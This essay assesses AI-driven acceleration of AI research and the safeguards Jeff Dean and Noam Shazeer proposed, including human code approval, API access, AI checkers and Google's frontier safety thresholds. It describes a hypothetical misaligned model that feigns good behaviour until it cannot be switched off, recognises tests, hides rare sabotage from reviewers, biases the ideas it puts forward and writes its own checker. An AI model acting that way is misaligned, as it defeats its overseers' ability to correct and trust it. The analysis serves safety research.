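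*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models a different limit, the research tasks that only people can do. Software progress can make AI researchers cheaper to run or let them take over more of these tasks. Because research tasks depend on each other, a company with a huge supply of cheap AI labour may still have to wait for its human staff. One task that still needs people could be explaining why a very large training run went wrong, which Shazeer left to "brilliant people" in a room. The model excludes compute shortages by design, so it does not settle the question Whitfill and Wu raised.

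### Google's two accounts

Laboratories can now measure some of these effects. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, reports "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", though some parts of the work are becoming automated while people remain involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of Google's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. It also reports that Google's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above that trend, which Google attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

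Google's leaders were more enthusiastic. *布林谈Gemini 4* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, relayed a Business Insider report on a discussion of Argon's development that Google released the same month. In that discussion, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said that AI development inside the company was accelerating and that its models had begun to help build their successors. In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) adds that he did not claim this process runs on its own.

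The October finding and Kavukcuoglu's remark are partly compatible. If ideas get harder to find, a laboratory needs more and more research effort to keep a steady pace. AI could supply much of that extra effort, and so be a major factor in progress, without making progress faster. The two statements also cover different periods. Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, three of them after Argon. But release frequency is a poor measure of research speed, because a company can make several versions of one model with different trade-offs between speed and depth.

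The safety report conflicts with Kavukcuoglu's and Brin's statements over Argon. If Kavukcuoglu meant to include Argon among the recent gains, he gave AI a larger role than the report did. Brin's claim that development was accelerating is even harder to reconcile with the report. The report deserves more weight on pace because it uses an internal index, whereas the published accounts of what the two men said include no measurements.

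### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (18 November 2026) that its agents completed 46% of the research tasks they were given in October that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates ranged from 25% for writing code that serves models to users to 79% for monitoring training runs. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices.

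These figures show rapid improvement in the kind of assistant Dean hoped for, but they are weak evidence about the speed of research as a whole. Suppose a researcher's work consisted entirely of such tasks, all of equal length, and checking the agents' work took no time. If agents completed 46% of the tasks, the researcher would be at most 1.85 times faster, because the other 54% would remain. Researchers also choose what to hand over and probably keep some of the hardest work for themselves.

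The clearest evidence of acceleration comes from Anthropic. METR staff spent 11 weeks examining the company for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) on an index that combines many benchmarks. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

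The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. Anthropic's earlier progress may have been greater than the index showed, which would make the recent change look too large. Or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Readers cannot judge for themselves, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Much of the public evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers. Progress may be slower in choosing research directions or interpreting a confusing result.

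Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its study. The extrapolation depends on the return on research staying high and on compute not running short, and the economic models leave both points open. A single doubling of pace could be the start of Patel's sequence or a one-off gain from giving a laboratory's researchers much better tools.

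## Dean's safeguards and the existential-risk argument

A research loop that only doubles a laboratory's pace still lets AI systems write more of the code that produces their successors. Patel asked in the interview's chapter "Fast takeoff and superalignment" how the possibility of a fast loop changed the two men's approach. Dean first described the benefits he hoped for in education, healthcare and access to information. He also wanted as many safeguards as possible against misinformation and automated hacking.

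Dean recommended Google's AI principles as a framework for weighing such trade-offs. Google rewrote them on 4 February 2025, between the recording and the episode's release. The new version drops a list of applications Google would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. It calls for human oversight and for benefits that substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks.

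### Dean's middle position

Dean described two extreme views. In one, AI systems become so much better than people at everything that they overwhelm humanity. In the other, they are amazing and nobody needs to worry about them. He put himself "somewhere in the middle". He wanted people to use policy and technical safeguards to steer AI towards beneficial uses and away from a future in which "the computer will take over". He called this an engineering problem and later said it was not an easy one.

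Dean mentioned a paper he had co-written, *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (Cuéllar, Dean and colleagues, 2024), which proposes 18 milestones for AI research that serves the public good. The paper draws on interviews with two dozen experts, including Barack Obama and the Nobel laureate John Jumper. It warns that the AI community may split between a laissez-faire attitude and calls for government overregulation.

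Dean summarised this differently for Patel, saying that both extremes took a laissez-faire view of people's role because both let AI develop along whatever path it takes. That is true of fatalists, but many people who fear that AI will overwhelm humanity want governments to restrict or stop it.

The paper also barely addresses Patel's question. Its section on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI capable across many kinds of task, describes recursive self-improvement, in which a system could contribute to computer science and so "further enhance the capacity of AGI systems". Cuéllar and colleagues welcome serious research on AGI but leave the topic out because their subject is current and near-term AI. They add only that progress towards AGI may accelerate both the benefits and the risks they discuss.

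Their safeguards depend on having time to react. They want people to work alongside AI systems and step in if one goes wrong, and they want developers to keep measuring a system's effects after release. They also note that unintended harms are often hard to predict until a technology is widely used, as with social networks. This is a good case for correcting AI as problems appear, provided people can still correct it after each one.

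In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan take another middle position, which deals directly with automated AI research. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it ends in superintelligence, and argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They want institutional reform and call society's resilience the most neglected defence. Dean's safeguards are mostly steps a developer takes before release, whereas resilience also helps if a developer fails.

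### The argument for catastrophe

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. The argument that automated AI research poses such a risk has four steps:

1. The loop is fast. Within a couple of years, it turns a fairly good AI researcher into a superhuman one.
2. The model that starts the loop has a goal its makers did not intend, and they do not notice.
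3. Its successors run as millions of copies, each as capable as the best engineers or more so.
4. By the time people discover the mistake, they can no longer undo it.

Patel covered all four, but said only that the mistake would be "harder to recover" from. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make a much stronger claim in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), arguing that everyone will die if anyone builds superhuman AI with anything like present methods.

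Dean largely accepted that progress would be fast, and later evidence of acceleration does not show whether that progress will compound. Yudkowsky and Soares rely less on compounding than Patel does, because they think superhuman AI would be just as dangerous if it arrived slowly.

Their main argument is about how a model could acquire an unintended goal. They say that engineers grow a model rather than craft it. Training makes the model behave well on the training tasks, but many different goals could produce that behaviour. They compare this with evolution, which favoured ancestors who liked sweet, energy-rich food and so produced people who enjoy sweeteners that contain no energy. The comparison is imperfect because engineers, unlike evolution, can examine a model during training and change the process, but it does explain how an unintended goal could arise.

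Dean did not dispute that this could happen, and he did not explain how Google would notice. His joke about where to get the training data for a million evil Jeff Deans may rest on the argument that models learn from examples, and nobody has a large collection of work by an evil Jeff Dean. But Patel was worried about a model that learns programming from ordinary data and acquires a bad goal by accident, which requires no evil examples. It would be unfair to treat the joke as Dean's considered answer.

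Dean also left the danger of many copies mostly unanswered. A million instances of one model share the same parameters, so a bad goal in one is likely to be in all of them, whereas a million human engineers have different loyalties and some would probably report a plot. A company can switch off instances that run on its own computers, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a sufficiently intelligent system would foresee this and behave well until nobody could switch it off.

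The last step separates a very bad accident from an existential catastrophe. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) calls a loss of control "bounded" if it is very damaging and hard, but not impossible, to contain, and "strict" if it is maximally severe and permanent. Patel's words fit either, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares mean the permanent kind. They argue that engineers usually learn from failures, but the first failure with a superhuman system could leave nobody to learn from it. Dean wanted to steer away from a computer with "unlimited control", so he took the outcome seriously, but he did not discuss how people could recover.

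A reader who gives each of the four steps a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, would put the probability of all four at about 6%. Yudkowsky and Soares would put it far higher. Even 6% is very high by the standards of aviation, Dean's example of good safety engineering. Aviation regulators expect a failure condition that could destroy an airliner to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours.

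### Aircraft software

Dean said that developers of aircraft software had "a pretty good record" of building safe systems for a risky task. Patel objected that nobody puts a 737 in a box with a lot of computers for a couple of years and gets back version 1,000. An aircraft's design stays the same while engineers certify it, but an automated research loop keeps changing the system they want to certify. Shazeer spoke next, and Dean did not return to the comparison.

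Aviation also depends on engineers understanding their software far better than anyone understands a large neural network. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, write that testing alone cannot establish that a critical system is safe, and that engineers also need "near-complete understanding" of how its critical parts behave. They consider such understanding infeasible for machine learning.

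Dean could best reply with their suggested alternative, which is to trust the AI component as little as possible and surround it with simpler systems that engineers can check thoroughly. In a laboratory, conventional software could cut a research agent off from the internet, cap its compute and prevent it from changing the records of its own experiments. These limits would work whatever the agent's goals were, and they could stay in place from one model to the next. But simple software can only enforce rules that engineers can state exactly, so it cannot determine whether a new training method will give the next model a hidden goal.

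Aviation also owes much of its safety record to accident investigations. Faulty flight-control software on the 737 MAX contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people. Regulators then grounded the aircraft until Boeing had corrected the design. This approach works only if people can still take the system out of service after it fails.

### Whether good behaviour is enough

Later in the interview, Dean praised work at Anthropic by his former intern Chris Olah and others, who had found a feature inside a language model that became active when the text was about the Golden Gate Bridge. But he was unsure that engineers needed this kind of knowledge. He said Google did not need to know what every neuron in Gemini was doing as long as the system's overall output and characteristics were good.

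This is reasonable for most products, but it fits badly with his aircraft comparison. It also fails in the case Patel described, where a misaligned model behaves well as long as that serves its purpose. Models increasingly recognise when people are testing them, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how they will behave elsewhere.

Research into how models work internally now offers partial help. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote that fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, so his team shifted towards safety work that could produce results within 18 months. The team has had more success translating a model's internal activity into text, and Anthropic already runs monitors that build on such tools. Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

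Dean was therefore probably right that engineers can make progress without explaining every neuron. But Anthropic is building these monitors because observing only a model's outward behaviour can miss something important.

### The human approval step

When Patel asked about letting Gemini 4 help with AI research, Dean's safeguard was to have a person decide which of its ideas entered the core code base. He thought this would let Google benefit from a partly self-improving system without letting it go "full-on self-improving" with nobody watching.

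This is a real safeguard because a change cannot enter the next model until somebody accepts it. Its weakness is how much work the system does before that decision. Suppose the system tests 100,000 ideas and puts forward 100, each with 200 lines of new code. A reviewer who reads 400 lines an hour needs 50 hours for the finalists. Reading the code for all 100,000 would take 50,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work for 25 people.

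The unread code still runs on the company's chips and uses its data, so a misaligned system could use that code to copy files or interfere with other experiments. The system also produces the results that determine the finalists, so it could favour ideas that suit its own goal. Reviewers might then choose carefully from a biased list.

Random checks would help, since reviewers could read the code of 1,000 experiments in 500 hours. If 1,000 of the 100,000 experiments were harmful, the sample would almost certainly include at least one. If only ten were harmful, the chance of including one would be about 10%, and the reviewers would still have to recognise the harm. The approval step therefore works better against frequent problems than against rare, deliberate sabotage.

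Review also slows the loop. If the search takes days and the review takes weeks, a company racing its competitors has a reason to shorten the review. Dean did not say how Google would resist that pressure.

### Access through an interface

Dean's next safeguard was to offer models only through a user interface or an API, which lets other programs use them. The company can then see what people do with a model and limit what it does for them. This helps against misuse, because someone who never gets a copy of the model would find it much harder to create Shazeer's million evil software engineers.

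Dean's idea does little about Patel's loop, which runs inside the company. The users there are Google's own researchers, and the model can access code and computers that outsiders can't. Google could route its research agents through an equally strict internal interface that records their actions and can block them. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes monitoring and prevention among the company's safeguards, in a section on "AI control". This extends Dean's idea to internal use, which he left out, but a person or another system still has to read the records.

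### Using AI to check AI

Shazeer proposed using language models to check output. He said analysing text seems easier than generating it, and that models able to spot problematic or dangerous output would solve many of these control problems.

Suppose ten of the 100,000 experiments are harmful, and a checking model catches 90% of the harmful ones while raising a false alarm on 1% of the rest. It would flag about 1,009 experiments, nine of them harmful. People could read all the flagged code in about 500 hours, the same time as the random check, which had only a 10% chance of including a harmful experiment.

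Patel objected that AI would eventually write much of the checkers' code too. If a misaligned model writes its own checker, or if the checker is a copy of it, the 90% catch rate could fall to almost nothing. A company could avoid this by using an older model as the checker and having people review its code before the loop starts. But the older model would fall further behind with each generation, and would eventually have to check work too advanced for it to evaluate.

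How easy checking is compared with doing the work also depends on the task. Anyone with a calculator can confirm that two numbers multiply to a third, even if they were very hard to find. Proving that a long program contains no hidden purpose can be harder than writing it, because the checker has to rule out every possible flaw when the author needs to hide only one. Shazeer's claim is strongest for work with a clear test of correctness and weakest for the sabotage Patel feared.

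### Google's formal thresholds

Dean did not name a test that Gemini 4 would have to pass. Google already had a written policy, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*. Version 1.0, from May 2024, listed machine-learning research among the areas in which a model's abilities could pose severe risks. Google DeepMind (2025) published version 2.0 on the same day that Google revised its AI principles.

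Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, sets two thresholds for AI research:

| Threshold | When a model reaches it | Recommended protection against theft |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration | People have used it to make AI progress substantially faster than in the past | Security level 3 |
| Automation | It can fully do the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost | Security level 4, across the whole industry |

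Once a model reaches either threshold, the company must prepare a safety case, a reasoned argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. A governance body must accept the case before the company releases the model or uses it internally for high-risk work, which explicitly includes automating machine-learning research. The policy, which is a much fuller answer to Patel than Dean gave, also has a lower threshold for models with enough situational awareness and skill at evading basic oversight to undermine human control.

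It still has gaps. The acceleration threshold depends on progress that has already sped up, so the company can confirm that a model has reached it only after the loop has begun to work. Google DeepMind sets earlier "alert thresholds" to give warning, but it ties the full assessment of a new model to the model's first external release, and researchers may be using the model before then. The requirement to reduce the risk of deployment also covers high-risk internal use but "not further development". In an automated loop, using one model internally is how the next one is developed, so the company would have to decide whether the requirement applies.

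Argon was still the only Gemini 4 model listed on Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page in late November 2026. The finding that it brought no significant end-to-end acceleration implies that it had not reached the acceleration threshold. People also remained involved in the research, which suggests it had not reached the automation threshold either. Google also tested whether Argon cheats, exploits loopholes in its instructions or oversteps them. Those tests are closer to Patel's question, because a model can be too weak to automate research and still have the wrong goals.

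Google DeepMind's most detailed technical plan is *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (April 2025), by Rohin Shah and colleagues. They propose two defences against misalignment. The first is to train the model well, with AI systems helping people judge answers too complex to assess unaided. The second is to monitor the model and restrict its permissions so that it can do little harm even if training fails. The second defence addresses Patel's concern better than the approval step does alone, because engineers plan from the start for a model with the wrong goals.

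Shah and colleagues expect capabilities to rise without large sudden jumps relative to the compute and research effort behind them, but they accept that automated research could make that effort grow much faster. People would then have little time to notice new problems, and AI systems might have to take over more of the safety research. The plan would then depend on having made those systems trustworthy before automated research became too fast for people to follow.
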